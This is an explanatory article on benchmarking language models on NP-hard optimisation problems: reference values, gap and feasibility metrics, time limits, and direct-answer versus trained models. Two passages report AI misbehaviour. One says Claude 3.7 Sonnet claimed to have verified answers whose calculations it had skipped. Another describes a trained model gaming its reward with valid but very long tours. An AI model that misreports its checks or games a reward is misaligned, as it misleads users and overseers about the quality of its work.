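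Some instances still have short proofs of optimality. A load that fills a lorry exactly to its weight limit must be the heaviest one allowed. In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson published a proof, which a reader could check by hand, that their tour of 49 American cities was the shortest possible.

Proofs for larger instances have the same structure but are far longer. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) gives a certificate for the chip-layout tour of length 142,382,641 that Concorde had proved optimal. Concorde's fractional tour, tightened by over 18,000 constraints, gives a lower bound of about 142,381,678, which puts the tour within 0.0007 per cent of the best possible. To close the remaining gap, the certificate splits the problem into cases, each with a lower bound above 142,382,640. Since all distances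 are whole numbers, no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641. Finding this proof took over 136 years of processor time and checking it took about 24 days, whereas checking the tour's length takes 85,900 additions.

A test that needs a proved optimum can therefore use only small instances or ones that somebody has already solved. The University of Waterloo's *LRA498378* lists a chip instance with 498,378 points that has been open since 2002 and has no lower bound. Changing a solved problem also means its optimum is no longer known. If one customer in berlin52 must be served before another, the shortest permitted tour may be longer than the original optimum of 7,542, and someone has to solve the instance again. The old optimum serves only as a lower bound, because an extra rule can't make the shortest tour shorter.

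On an instance that has already been solved to optimality, a model can at best match the known solution, perhaps in less time. A test that counts only exact matches gives a score of zero both to Helsgaun's first tour, which was 0.09 per cent longer than the optimal tour, and to a random ordering of the bars.

### Seven possible references

| Reference | What a score against it shows | Main weakness |
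|---|---|---|
| Known optimum | The exact distance from the best possible | Exists only for small or solved instances |
| Planted target | Whether the solution reaches a value that the test maker knows to be reachable | The target may be easy to beat, and a pass/fail check ignores near misses |
| Exact solver's output | The distance from what a standard tool finds in the same time | May be far from the optimum if the solver ran out of time |
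| Best-known solution | The distance from the best anyone has recorded | Moves whenever somebody improves the record |
| Lower bound | The most the solution can be above the optimum | A loose bound makes a good solution look bad |
| Strong baseline | Whether the new method improves on an existing one | Depends on how well the tester set up the old method |
| Ranks of human competitors | The position in a particular field of entrants | Depends on who entered |

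Contests with no known best score use ranks. The other references differ in how much a good score proves.

Exact solvers can produce a reference solution for almost any problem that can be written as constraints and an objective. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of 180 tasks from the operations research literature, runs the solver Gurobi on one processor core for up to one hour. On 471 of the 900 large instances, Gurobi stopped without proving optimality, and the median gap between its solution and its bound on the optimum was 24.3 per cent. A program that comes within 1 per cent of such a reference may be almost optimal or more than a fifth away from the optimum, and readers cannot tell which from the score.

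The reference also depends on how the tester formulates the problem. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) compared two formulations of one problem, giving Gurobi 60 seconds per instance. On the 1,100 instances that at least one formulation settled, Gurobi solved 65 per cent with the first and 96 per cent with the second. The mean final gap was 15.2 per cent with the first and 5.1 per cent with the second.

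Some benchmarks score solutions against a heuristic's result. For the travelling salesman problem, *NP-Engine* uses a nearest-city heuristic with local improvements and calls the results "ground truth". It divides the length of the heuristic's tour by the length of the model's and gives 1 as the highest possible score. But a model that finds a shorter tour than the heuristic would score above 1.

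Best-known solutions are much stronger, because many people have tried to beat them, but the gap to them changes whenever someone finds a better one. *Updates* (2026), from the routing library CVRPLib, recorded improvements almost daily in November 2026. On 7 November, the best solution for XTW-n1001, in which vans must reach customers within set hours, used 36 vans and had length 80,903. By 22 November, the length with 36 vans was 79,096. A program that equalled the 7 November record would therefore have had a gap of 2.3 per cent by 22 November. Length is also only part of the objective. On 19 November, the library accepted a solution for XTW-n895 with 21 vans and length 56,608 as an improvement on one with 22 vans and length 50,342. A benchmark that compared only lengths would have scored the new record as 12 per cent worse than the old one.

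CVRPLib's rules distinguish between finding a better solution and proving that a solution is optimal. Anyone can submit a better solution, and the library adds it after checking it. Someone who claims that a solution is optimal must also provide a citable reference for the method.

### Grading against a lower bound

Suppose a model finds a tour of length 103, and a solver has proved that no tour is shorter than 100. The model's tour is then at most 3 per cent above the optimum, even if nobody knows the shortest tour. It may be optimal. If the shortest tour has length 102, the true gap is just under 1 per cent, and the solver's bound is 2 units below the optimum.

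A solution can be scored against a proven lower bound even when a proof of optimality is out of reach. For 1,331,906,450 stars, a team at the University of Waterloo has a tour of 4,961,937,077 parsecs and a proof that none is shorter than 4,943,597,110, so the tour is less than 0.4 per cent longer than the shortest possible. For about two million stars, the corresponding figure in the university's *3D Star TSPs* is 0.00074 per cent. In the university's *PJH17845*, an instance with 17,845 cities, the best tour is 48,092 long and the bound is 48,083. The instance counts as open, but that tour can be no more than 0.02 per cent longer than the shortest one.

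Such tight bounds come from decades of work on one problem. Gurobi's median gap of 24.3 per cent in *FrontierOR* is more typical of large problems with unusual constraints. A gap of that size may come from a poor solution, a weak bound or both. Two models can still be ranked on one instance when the bound is loose, since the shorter tour is better whatever the bound, but a loose bound cannot show whether the better model's tour could be much shorter.

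### Gap, ratio and feasibility rate

For a problem where smaller is better, let $c$ be the value of the model's solution and $r > 0$ the reference value. The usual measures are

$$\text{gap} = 100\% \times \frac{c - r}{r}, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{c}{r}, \qquad \text{feasibility rate} = \frac{\text{feasible solutions}}{\text{all instances}}.$$

If $r$ is the optimum, $c/r$ is the approximation ratio, which is the quantity that approximation guarantees bound. A tour of length 150 has a ratio of 1.5 and a gap of 50 per cent when the optimum is 100. If $r$ is only the best-known solution or a solver's output, the gap can be negative, meaning the model's solution is better than the reference. The sign of the gap is reversed for problems where larger is better.

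The primal gap, a different formula with a similar name, divides the difference by the larger of the two values, so it never exceeds 100 per cent when both are positive. The tour of 150 then has a gap of 33 per cent, and a tour of 1,000 has a gap of 90 per cent instead of 900. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) use this version in *FrontierCO*, a benchmark of eight problems with up to ten million cities, and warn that it differs from the one common in routing research. The two formulas give similar results for small gaps but not for large ones.

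How results are summarised over many instances matters even more. Suppose model A finds the shortest tour on 4 of 10 instances and a tour 20 per cent too long on the other 6, while model B's tours are always 1 per cent too long.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 40% | 0% |
| Mean gap | 12% | 1% |
| Median gap | 20% | 1% |
| Tours within 1% of the shortest | 40% | 100% |

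A haulage firm that pays by the kilometre would choose B, which has the smaller mean gap. A mathematician who needs one exactly optimal arrangement would choose A, which has the higher exact-match accuracy. Running both models and keeping the shorter tour gives a mean gap of 0.6 per cent, so A is worth having even for the firm if it has time to run both. Neither metric alone shows the value of both models. Anyone scoring coding agents against public records faces the same choice between counting record hits and averaging gaps.

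Mean gap also weights every instance equally. A 10 per cent gap on a 50 km round adds 5 km, while a 1 per cent gap on a 2,000 km round adds 20 km. A test meant to predict a fuel bill should therefore divide the total excess distance by the total reference distance.

Many benchmarks count the share of instances solved to within a chosen distance of the reference. This limits the effect of a few terrible results, but the score then depends on the threshold. *FrontierOR* uses 1 per cent and also reports thresholds from 0 to 10 per cent. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 came first and second at every threshold. Lower down, the order changed on the share of instances that a program solved within the threshold and at least as fast as Gurobi. GPT-5.3-Codex trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0 per cent and led it at 10 per cent. A difference of a point or two between models in the middle of such a table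 therefore means little.

Averages over different problems hide even more. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, FunSearch, a system in which a language model evolves programs, beat the specialised solver HGS on the hard vehicle-routing instances. But its mean gap over the hard instances of all eight problems was 30.7 per cent, the worst of the three language-model systems.

### Infeasible solutions

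A solution that breaks a constraint has no meaningful gap to the reference value. Benchmark designers leave such instances out of the average, assign them the worst score, or report the feasibility rate separately.

Leaving out infeasible answers can make a weak model look excellent. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) tested four models on scheduling problems, which they had to express in a formal notation. Every model had a median gap to the best-known value of 0.0 per cent, but this counted only feasible schedules, which the models produced for 15.0 to 55.3 per cent of instances. A median of zero means at least half of the feasible schedules matched the best-known value. For a model with 15 per cent feasibility, this guarantees a match on only 7.5 per cent of all instances.

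Models may also fail on different instances, so their average solution quality is measured over different sets. On the 200 tasks in *ConstraintBench* (2026), o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 both found feasible solutions for 50.5 per cent, but the average quality of those solutions was 89.0 per cent for o4-mini and 94.0 for Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had better feasible solutions than GPT-5.2 but fewer of them. In *FrontierOR*, Kimi K3's feasible solutions were on average about 5 per cent better than Gurobi's, the largest advantage of any model, but it found them for only 39 per cent of instances, against 69 per cent for Claude Fable 5.

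One remedy is to compare two models only on instances where both succeed. *FrontierOR* does this for every pair, and most of the differences shrink. LLaMA-4-Maverick, the weakest model overall with 9 per cent feasibility, was slightly better than Kimi K3 on the instances where both succeeded. But a weak model tends to succeed on the easier instances, so this comparison favours it.

Giving infeasible solutions the worst score has the opposite effect to leaving them out. *NP-Engine* gives them a ratio of zero, and Feng and colleagues give them a gap of 100 per cent. Suppose program P finds the optimum on 5 of 10 instances and breaks a constraint on the rest, while program Q is always feasible with a gap of 2 per cent. If the infeasible solutions are left out, P's mean gap is 0 per cent and Q's is 2 per cent. Counting each infeasible solution as a gap of 100 per cent raises P's mean to 50 per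 cent, so Q now ranks first.

Neither figure describes what happens in a firm, because a planner who gets an invalid plan will usually fall back on the existing method. If that method has a gap of 5 per cent, P's mean gap in use is 2.5 per cent, slightly worse than Q's. If the existing method's gap is 3 per cent, P's mean gap is 1.5 per cent and P is the better choice. The fallback works only if a checker catches the invalid plan, so the feasibility rate should always be reported with the gap.

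A high feasibility rate can also be misleading, because some constraints are easy to satisfy. For example, any order of the cities is a valid tour if every pair of cities has a direct link. *NP-Engine* reports that its trained model had the highest feasibility rate in the comparison, 93.1 per cent, but an average ratio of only 46.6 per cent. OpenAI's o3 had a feasibility rate of 91.5 per cent and an average ratio of 76.9 per cent. On the two planning tasks, the travelling salesman problem and the search for a cycle through all points of a network, the trained model produced valid tours 98.2 per cent of the time, but most were very long, and its average ratio was 28.9 per cent.

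### The time limit

A heuristic that builds a tour quickly may have a gap of 3 per cent after ten seconds and never get below 2. A slower search may still be at 12 per cent after ten seconds, but reach 2 per cent after five minutes and 0.5 per cent after an hour. A benchmark would rank the quick heuristic first with a time limit of one minute and the slower search first with a limit of one hour. A courier firm that reroutes vans during the day needs a route within about a minute, while an airline that plans next month's crews can wait much longer than an hour.

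The time limit for the reference matters too. Where no record existed, Feng and colleagues ran a strong solver for up to two hours to create one, then gave the competing methods one hour.

The main score in *FrontierOR* is the share of instances where a program returns a feasible solution within 1 per cent of Gurobi's and takes no longer than Gurobi did. Claude Fable 5 came within 1 per cent of Gurobi on 60 per cent of all instances but on only 53 per cent of those from the 50 hard tasks. Its main score was nevertheless higher on the hard tasks, at 51 per cent compared with 39 per cent overall. Gurobi used nearly the whole hour on almost all the hard instances, so nearly any program that finished in time also counted as fast enough.

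Replacing Gurobi with algorithms from the papers behind the tasks made the test stricter. Claude Fable 5's main score fell from 39 to 22 per cent, while the share of its solutions within 1 per cent of the reference fell only from 60 to 58 per cent. The specialised algorithms beat the model mainly on speed. The benchmark team reimplemented them in Python, and these versions may be slower than the originals, so the true difference could be larger.

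A score can also cover the whole run. The primal-dual integral, which *Constraint Matters* (2025) uses with a limit of 800 seconds, adds up over time the relative difference between the best solution so far and the solver's lower bound. A solver with a difference of 10 per cent for 100 seconds and zero afterwards scores $0.10 \times 100 = 10$. One that stays at 2 per cent for all 800 seconds scores 16, which is worse, even though it was ahead at the beginning. Early progress improves the score and later progress still counts, but the measure requires a lower bound, which most heuristics do not produce.

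### The case for tests with known answers

A test maker who plants solutions and uses a pass/fail check needs no solver, no table of records and no rule for averaging gaps. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the checker returns true or false and gives a reason for each failure, such as that a travelling salesman solution is not a tour or is longer than the target.

Such tests are cheap to score, and generating new instances costs almost nothing. Nearly all the money goes to running the models. With 90 instances at each difficulty level, that cost ranged from about $10 for GPT-4o-mini to $522 for o3-mini.

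Subset-sum results also stay comparable over time, because whether a subset adds up to its target never changes. A gap to a routing record goes out of date when someone finds a better solution, and a gap to one record from early November 2026 was out of date by the end of the month. A hundred planted subset-sum instances of fixed length and density are therefore a better test of whether this year's model searches more carefully than last year's than a gap to a reference that changes.

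A known-answer test can also accept solutions that are close to optimal. If the shortest tour has length 7,542, the test maker can ask for a tour of at most 7,617, which is 1 per cent longer, and still use a pass/fail check. The limit is harder to set when it is based on a planted tour that nobody has proved optimal. If the planted tour is much longer than the shortest one, a simple heuristic will pass, and if the two are close in length, the test may reject solutions that are good enough for a dispatcher to use.

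## Models that answer directly, from subset sum to the travelling salesman

Since 2023, several groups have tested models on NP-hard problems by asking them to answer directly, without code, and scores have risen quickly. In 2023 the average model almost never found the best solution to an optimisation problem, even a small one. By early 2026, on a different and broader test, the best models found it for about 90 per cent of small instances and 60 per cent of larger ones. These scores mostly measure how reliably a model keeps track of a long search in text, a skill only loosely related to designing an algorithm.

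### Complexity classes as a scale of difficulty

*NPHardEval* (2023) has nine tasks, three from each of three complexity classes. The tasks in P are finding a number's position in a list after sorting it, counting the edits that turn one string into another, and finding the shortest route between two points. The NP-complete tasks are the yes/no versions of the travelling salesman problem and graph colouring, plus the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit). The NP-hard tasks are the optimisation versions of the travelling salesman problem and graph colouring, plus meeting scheduling. Each task has 100 questions spread over ten difficulty levels, for a total of 900. In the yes/no colouring task, for example, the networks grow from 6 points and 6 links to 15 points and 24 links.

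The score weights each level by its number, so level 10 counts ten times as much as level 1. A model that solves everything up to level 5 and nothing above it scores 15/55, or about 0.27. Twelve models of the time, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, averaged 0.24 on the P tasks, 0.25 on the NP-complete tasks and 0.02 on the NP-hard tasks.

The models did equally well on the lower two of the three complexity classes, although the benchmark treats the classes as steps of increasing difficulty. Complexity classes describe problems with no limit on instance size, so they don't determine whether a 15-point colouring question is harder than a string comparison. Even within P, GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 on the sorted list and 0.54 on the string edits.

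*NPHardEval* also draws the line between NP-complete and NP-hard in the wrong place. It describes its three NP-hard tasks as not reducible to NP-complete problems, which is true only in the narrow sense that a single yes/no answer cannot contain a route. As explained earlier, the answers to several thousand yes/no questions about tour lengths are enough to find the shortest tour. The same approach works for colouring and meeting scheduling, so a fast method for any of the NP-complete tasks would give a fast method for all three NP-hard ones. The benchmark classes knapsack as NP-complete, even though its version asks for the greatest total value and is therefore an optimisation problem.

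A simpler explanation for the fall from 0.25 to 0.02 is the form of the answer. Two of the three NP-complete tasks accept "yes" or "no", and always giving the more common answer would be right at least half the time. A random tour through ten cities has one chance in 181,440 of being the shortest, if only one is. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 0.63 on the yes/no travelling salesman task and 0.02 on finding the shortest route between two points, which is a much easier problem for a computer. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.14 on the same travelling salesman task. A habit of preferring one answer explains this pattern more easily than skill at routing does. The benchmark's designers concede that lucky guesses may have inflated the yes/no scores.

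They also tested whether someone could cheat by training on old questions. They fine-tuned three open models on questions and bare answers from one to five earlier versions of the benchmark, then tested them on levels 1 to 10 and on new, larger levels 11 to 20. On the sorted list, Mistral-7B rose from 0.15 to 1.00 at the lower levels. On shortest routes, Qwen-14B rose from 0.02 to 0.40 at the lower levels but fell from 0.14 to 0.11 at the higher ones, so its gain did not carry over to larger instances.

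Every fine-tuned model scored zero on the NP-complete tasks, and *NPHardEval* concludes that NP-complete problems are inherently hard to cheat on. But Mistral-7B had scored 0.63 on the yes/no travelling salesman questions before fine-tuning, and a model that had learned only to answer "yes" every time should still get some of them right. Since all three models scored zero across five rounds of training, it seems more likely that the checker could no longer read their answers. The experiment also covers only one way of training. A later project, described below, trained a small model on generated instances and got very different results.

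### Raising the size until the models fail

All 25 problems in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues are NP-complete, so it does not compare complexity classes. Models must write out a solution rather than just answer yes or no. Each prompt contains a description of the problem, one solved example and the instance to solve. There are about ten levels of difficulty, which differ mostly in instance size. Yang and colleagues tested ten models released between July 2024 and March 2025 on 90 new instances at each level. For the travelling salesman problem, a tour passes if it is no longer than a stated limit. The table gives the percentage of instances that each of four models solved.

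| Level | Cities | Length limit | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 | 97 |
| 2 | 8 | 100 | 98 | 99 | 62 | 76 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 90 | 97 | 53 | 59 |
| 4 | 12 | 100 | 83 | 99 | 28 | 40 |
| 5 | 15 | 100 | 86 | 87 | 31 | 22 |
| 6 | 17 | 200 | 80 | 78 | 30 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 200 | 54 | 62 | 30 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 200 | 51 | 24 | 19 | 2 |
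| 9 | 30 | 200 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 300 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

With 90 instances per level, a score near 50 per cent is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the table does not show whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1 is better at 20 cities. The difference at 25 cities is too large to be due to chance.

o3-mini failed on a fifth of the five-city instances, which have only 12 different tours each, probably because of slips in copying, adding or formatting. At 12 cities there are about 20 million tours, far too many to list in an answer, but DeepSeek-R1 passed 99 per cent of the time. This was possible because the task only requires a tour under the limit, so a sensible heuristic and a few corrections are enough, without proving that no shorter tour exists.

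The levels change both the number of cities and the tightness of the distance limit. The limit allows an average distance of 6.7 per link at 15 cities, 11.8 at 17 and 6.7 again at 30. If the generator draws distances from the same range each time, level 6 (17 cities) leaves more slack than level 5 (15 cities). Scores hardly changed between those two levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's steepest fall came between 25 and 30 cities, where the average distance allowed per link shrinks.

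The headline result is that strong models' success rates fall below 10 per cent on the benchmark. This holds for all ten models on the travelling salesman problem with 40 cities, but it is a loose summary of the other problems, since o3-mini stayed above 10 per cent at the top level on seven of the twelve problems for which Yang and colleagues publish results. More importantly, they adjusted the levels after seeing how models performed, so that the success rate would be above 90 per cent at level 1 and below 10 per cent at level 10. They argue that this isn't circular, because people chose the size parameters and the models' scores only helped to order and trim them. That defends the ranking of the levels, but a low score at level 10 still depends on where the scale ends, and it shows which sizes were too hard for the models of early 2025. A stronger model would need a longer scale, which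 the generator can supply.

Subset sum is one of the 13 problems for which the benchmark defines levels but reports no accuracy. The levels run from 5 numbers of at most 100 (level 1) through 80 numbers of at most 800 (level 5) and 200 of at most 2,000 (level 10) to 600 of at most 2,000 (level 13). The instances become denser as they grow, which makes them easier in one respect. Suppose a model adds up numbers until the total is close to the target, then tries to remove the remaining difference by swapping one number in the total for one outside it. If the values are evenly spread and half the numbers are in the total, about 2 such swaps should work at level 5, 5 at level 10 and 45 at level 13. A solution is therefore easier to find in the longer lists, provided the model can add up the numbers without a mistake, some 300 of them at level 13.

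The closest published evidence comes from a related task, dividing a list of numbers into groups with nearly equal totals. With 100 numbers and three groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 64 per cent of instances, GPT-4o on 48 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 on 39 per cent. With 300 numbers, no model got above 18 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 was much better than GPT-4o at finding travelling salesman tours, so its longer reasoning evidently helped less with bookkeeping over a long list.

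The 3-SAT levels show the same mismatch between size and difficulty. Each has as many clauses as variables, up to 80 of each, and this ratio is far below the threshold where random formulas become hard for solvers. With 80 variables and 80 clauses, roughly one random assignment in 44,000 satisfies the formula. A short routine usually solves it by repeatedly finding a variable that appears only with "not" or only without it, setting that variable to satisfy its clauses, and deleting those clauses. DeepSeek-R1 solved 13 per cent of these formulas and GPT-4o solved none.

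The models mostly failed at bandwidth, the problem of placing the points of a network in a row so that linked points stay close together, even on small instances. At level 10 there are eight points, and linked points may be at most two places apart. Eight points have only 40,320 possible orders, but no model succeeded more than 8 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models were unfamiliar with the problem. By contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 74 per cent of the largest instances of a string-merging problem, with prompts of more than 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

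### Newer models and more realistic descriptions

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World*, tested newer models on 43 optimisation problems without allowing code or solvers. The problems cover areas such as routing, scheduling and packing, and include the knapsack problem but not subset sum. Most direct-answering benchmarks generate instances from simple random distributions, but this one adapts them from established collections such as TSPLIB. Library instances are too large to handle in text, so the team cut out smaller ones, for example by sampling 20 points from a network of 200. They then wrapped each in an everyday story and presented some of the data in prose and some in tables. The benchmark has 50 instances of each problem at each of three sizes, 6,450 in all, with descriptions of 190 to about 10,000 words.

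The table gives the percentage of answers that were feasible and the percentage that matched the solver's reference solution, for small, medium and large instances. The newest models tested came out in late 2025, and models released since then are stronger.

| Model | Feasible (small / medium / large) | Optimal (small / medium / large) | Tokens per answer (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 / 98.0 / 95.5 | 90.9 / 72.8 / 57.2 | 16,646 |
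| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.8 / 97.5 / 95.4 | 91.6 / 76.8 / 60.9 | 27,700 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 98.7 / 96.8 / 92.9 | 88.2 / 69.1 / 54.1 | 19,403 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 93.4 / 86.1 / 78.5 | 72.1 / 47.7 / 31.1 | 4,019 |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 70.4 / 58.1 / 48.9 | 38.7 / 17.5 / 7.8 | 3,328 |

The best models obeyed all the rules in about 95 per cent of their answers to large instances. The models of 2023 could not do this even on small ones. Finding the optimum was harder. GPT-5.1's share of optimal answers fell from 91 per cent on small instances to 57 per cent on large ones, even though it used two and a half times as many tokens there.

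When the models missed the optimum, they often missed it by a lot. Jiang and colleagues average the logarithm of one plus the gap over all feasible answers. If the logarithm is natural, GPT-5.1's average of 0.17 on large instances corresponds to a typical gap of about 19 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash's to about 9 per cent. These averages include answers that were exactly optimal. Without them, the typical gap is roughly 50 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 28 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. A few problems probably account for much of this. For example, if the goal is to minimise lateness and the best schedule is one minute late, a schedule that is three minutes late has a gap of 200 per cent.

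The travelling salesman problem belongs to a group of 11 routing and network problems that were harder than the rest. Over all three sizes, GPT-5.1 found the optimum on 58 per cent of instances in this group, compared with 94 per cent for six covering and selection problems. Problems that minimise the worst case, such as the finishing time of the last job, were also hard, with 56 per cent solved optimally. Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that a single local mistake can determine the worst case, and so the whole score.

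Every instance in that test comes as a story, so the test cannot show whether the story itself makes the problem harder. To examine this, Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller built EHOP, a 2025 dataset that presents each kind of NP-hard problem as a textbook would, as an everyday situation, and with one of its rules inverted. Across several prompting methods, models solved the textbook versions more accurately than the other two. Duchnowski and colleagues take this as evidence that models adapt solutions they saw in training. A dispatcher's problem never arrives in textbook form, so a benchmark that uses textbook wording will probably overstate how well the same model would do on it.

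### How a long search in text goes wrong

A model that works through a correct method in text can still fail because of occasional errors. Checking one tour of 40 cities takes about 80 small steps, since the model has to look up 40 distances and add them. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, it completes the check without error 92 per cent of the time. Unless the model corrects its mistakes, a search of 1,000 such steps succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 steps almost never does. The exact method of Bellman, Held and Karp needs about 600,000 steps for 12 cities, so a model that writes 20,000 tokens cannot be carrying it out. It has to use heuristics and stop searching at a sensible point.

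DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces contain the kinds of error this predicts. Yang and colleagues found that it miscounted and misadded, sometimes while numbering 80 items one by one. It also skipped checks that it described as too time-consuming, repeated the same argument without progress, and tried to adapt the solved example in the prompt to an instance with different data. On some hard instances it gave up and submitted what it called "an educated guess". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failed attempts were shorter. It typically outlined a sound approach, left out the detailed calculation and then stated that it had verified the answer.

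The checker's error reports distinguish these failures from formatting errors. For the travelling salesman problem, it reports whether an answer has the wrong number of cities, names a city that does not exist, misses or repeats a city, or is a valid tour over the limit. Only the last is a failure to optimise. Answers that the program cannot read fall into a separate category. QwQ-32B, an open model, reached its 7,500-token limit in 65 per cent of cases and often never wrote a final answer. Raising the limit to 32,768 tokens did not help much. In the newer test by Jiang and colleagues, almost a third of the infeasible answers broke a timing rule, such as one against using a machine for two jobs at once, and another 13 per cent ran out of tokens.

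In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, token use rose with difficulty and then fell at the highest levels, for instance in DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They interpret the fall as a breakdown of reasoning, which fits the guesses in DeepSeek-R1's records. Jiang and colleagues saw a steady rise from small to large instances, but they had chosen sizes that models could manage, and token use may fall only on larger ones. They also counted how many instances each model had solved within a given number of tokens. The share of feasible answers rose quickly and then levelled off, while the share of optimal answers rose more slowly and levelled off much lower, so the extra tokens mainly helped models satisfy the constraints.

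In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), Balachandran and colleagues at Microsoft tested how much extra computation helped nine models on eight kinds of task, including 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem. Longer reasoning helped less as instances became more complex, and using more tokens did not reliably raise accuracy. All the models improved substantially when they could make repeated attempts and a perfect checker picked out a correct one. For subset sum or a tour with a length limit, such a checker takes only a few lines of code. But a model that proposes answers for a program to check is no longer answering directly, and a firm that can run the checker can usually run a solver too.

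### Training models to write out solutions

*NP-Engine* trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on generated instances of ten problems and tested it on larger instances. The travelling salesman instances in the test have 45 to 55 cities. The subset sum instances have 15 to 20 numbers between 1 and 15, which makes them so dense that many subsets reach the target. The published scores combine subset sum with knapsack and set cover. On this group in 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 98.5 per cent of the reference quality, the trained model 79.1 per cent and GPT-4o 9.3 per cent, with infeasible answers counted as zero.

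After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on the travelling salesman problem alone, its share of valid tours rose from 4 to 100 per cent. Its average quality rose from 1.9 to 29.0 per cent, so its tours were still roughly three and a half times as long as those of a simple heuristic.

The reward explains much of this. The model lost 1.5 points for an invalid answer and earned between 0 and 1 for a valid one, depending on its quality. Replacing an invalid tour with a terrible valid one therefore gained at least 1.5 points, while improving that tour to the heuristic's level gained at most 1. The model could collect most of the reward by naming each city once, without considering the distances. A version trained without the heuristic's tours as a reference produced valid answers 90 per cent of the time, with an average quality of 25.6 per cent across all answers. Counting only the valid answers, the average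 was about 28 per cent, almost the same as the 29 per cent for the version trained with the reference. Rewarding shorter tours seems to have made almost no difference to their length.

Larger general models gave feasible answers less often than the fully trained small model, but their feasible answers were better. On the two planning tasks described earlier, OpenAI's o3 gave a feasible answer 74 per cent of the time, and those answers averaged about 88 per cent of the reference quality. GPT-4o gave a feasible answer 52 per cent of the time, with an average quality of 57 per cent. The small model's figures were 98 and 29 per cent.

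A different training method gives better solutions. *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (2025), an earlier paper from the group that built the 43-problem test, also starts from a seven-billion-parameter model. The group first trained it to imitate solutions from specialised solvers, then rewarded it for feasibility and quality. Its average gaps on seven NP-hard problems ranged from 1.03 to 8.20 per cent, smaller than those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

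Textbook heuristics for the travelling salesman problem provide a comparison for these gaps. In experiments that David Johnson and Lyle McGeoch published in the 1990s on random points in the plane, the nearest-city heuristic gave tours about 25 per cent too long. Swapping pairs of links reduced the excess to about 5 per cent, and the more elaborate Lin–Kernighan method reduced it to about 2 per cent. The trained model therefore performs in the range of methods that a student can program in an afternoon and that run in a fraction of a second. It also learned from the output of better solvers. The model could still be useful if it handled many problems for which nobody had written a heuristic, but training it required a solver for each of the seven problems.

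### Is it a fair test of reasoning?

Defenders of direct answering accept that it is a poor way to plan deliveries, but they use it to measure how well a model reasons on its own. Jiang and colleagues argue that when a model calls a solver, the solver's search and constraint handling mix with the model's own contribution, so nobody can tell how much of the result is due to each.

Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect general ability. Yang and colleagues found that their models' average scores had a correlation of 0.80 with a test of graduate-level science questions and 0.82 with a ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers. These figures are rough because they cover only about ten models, but they suggest that strong models do well on all three. This gives some support to the claim that direct answering measures reasoning. It also means that a haulage firm would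 learn little from the score beyond what it could learn from a general ranking.

Training results offer weaker support. After training on all ten problems, the model from *NP-Engine* improved by an average of 3.2 points on five unrelated tests, from 50.4 to 53.6. The largest gain, 6.1 points, was on following instructions, which is plausible because the training penalised every badly formatted answer. The 4.1-point gain on graduate-level science represents eight more correct answers out of 198, which could be luck.

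A practical objection to testing direct answers is that choosing the right tool is part of reasoning well. A competent analyst planning a route through 40 cities would use a program, and insisting on working it out in prose would be bad reasoning. Yang and colleagues come close to this view when they list manual calculation "instead of programming" among DeepSeek-R1's faults, although their test gave the model no way to run a program. They also observed models writing code in their answers to hard instances, but the code was never run.

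They reply that tools would not make their benchmark obsolete, but this is true only for instances much larger or harder than those they publish. A program that keeps a table of reachable totals solves subset sum with 600 numbers of at most 2,000 in about a second, and exact solvers routinely handle tours of 40 cities.

The two sides disagree mainly about what to infer from the results. A direct-answering score is good evidence about work that a model must do in text, such as following many interacting rules through a long document, where one mistake can make the result wrong. It provides very little evidence about whether the model could choose or write a good algorithm. A model that searches badly in text may still pass the problem to a solver almost without error, as GPT-4 Turbo did with the 3-SAT menus described earlier.

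## Models that write a solver from a problem description

When a model may write a program instead of a solution, the computer does the searching and the arithmetic, so the model can't spoil an answer by adding up 40 distances incorrectly. The model has to understand the problem, choose a method and write code that finishes in time. On four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, with 8 to 180 problems each, the programs mostly fell well short of the best existing methods. A study from August 2026 reports that the strongest model it tested, GPT-5.6-Sol, nearly matched those methods, but the same model did poorly on one of the four benchmarks.

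### From description to program

The model receives a description of the problem and an interface that specifies the input and output formats. For vehicle routing, the input might be a list of customers with their locations and orders, and the output a list of routes. The model writes a program, and the test system runs it on a few practice instances. The system then returns feedback, such as an error message, the name of a broken constraint or the length of the routes. The model revises the program, and after a set number of rounds the final version runs on held-out instances under a time limit.

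Benchmarks differ in how much feedback they give the model. In the basic test of *FrontierOR*, the model gets up to five rounds to fix crashes but isn't told when its solution breaks a constraint, for example by overloading a van. Other benchmarks report broken constraints and scores, and some allow dozens of attempts. The same model can therefore look much better on one benchmark than on another.

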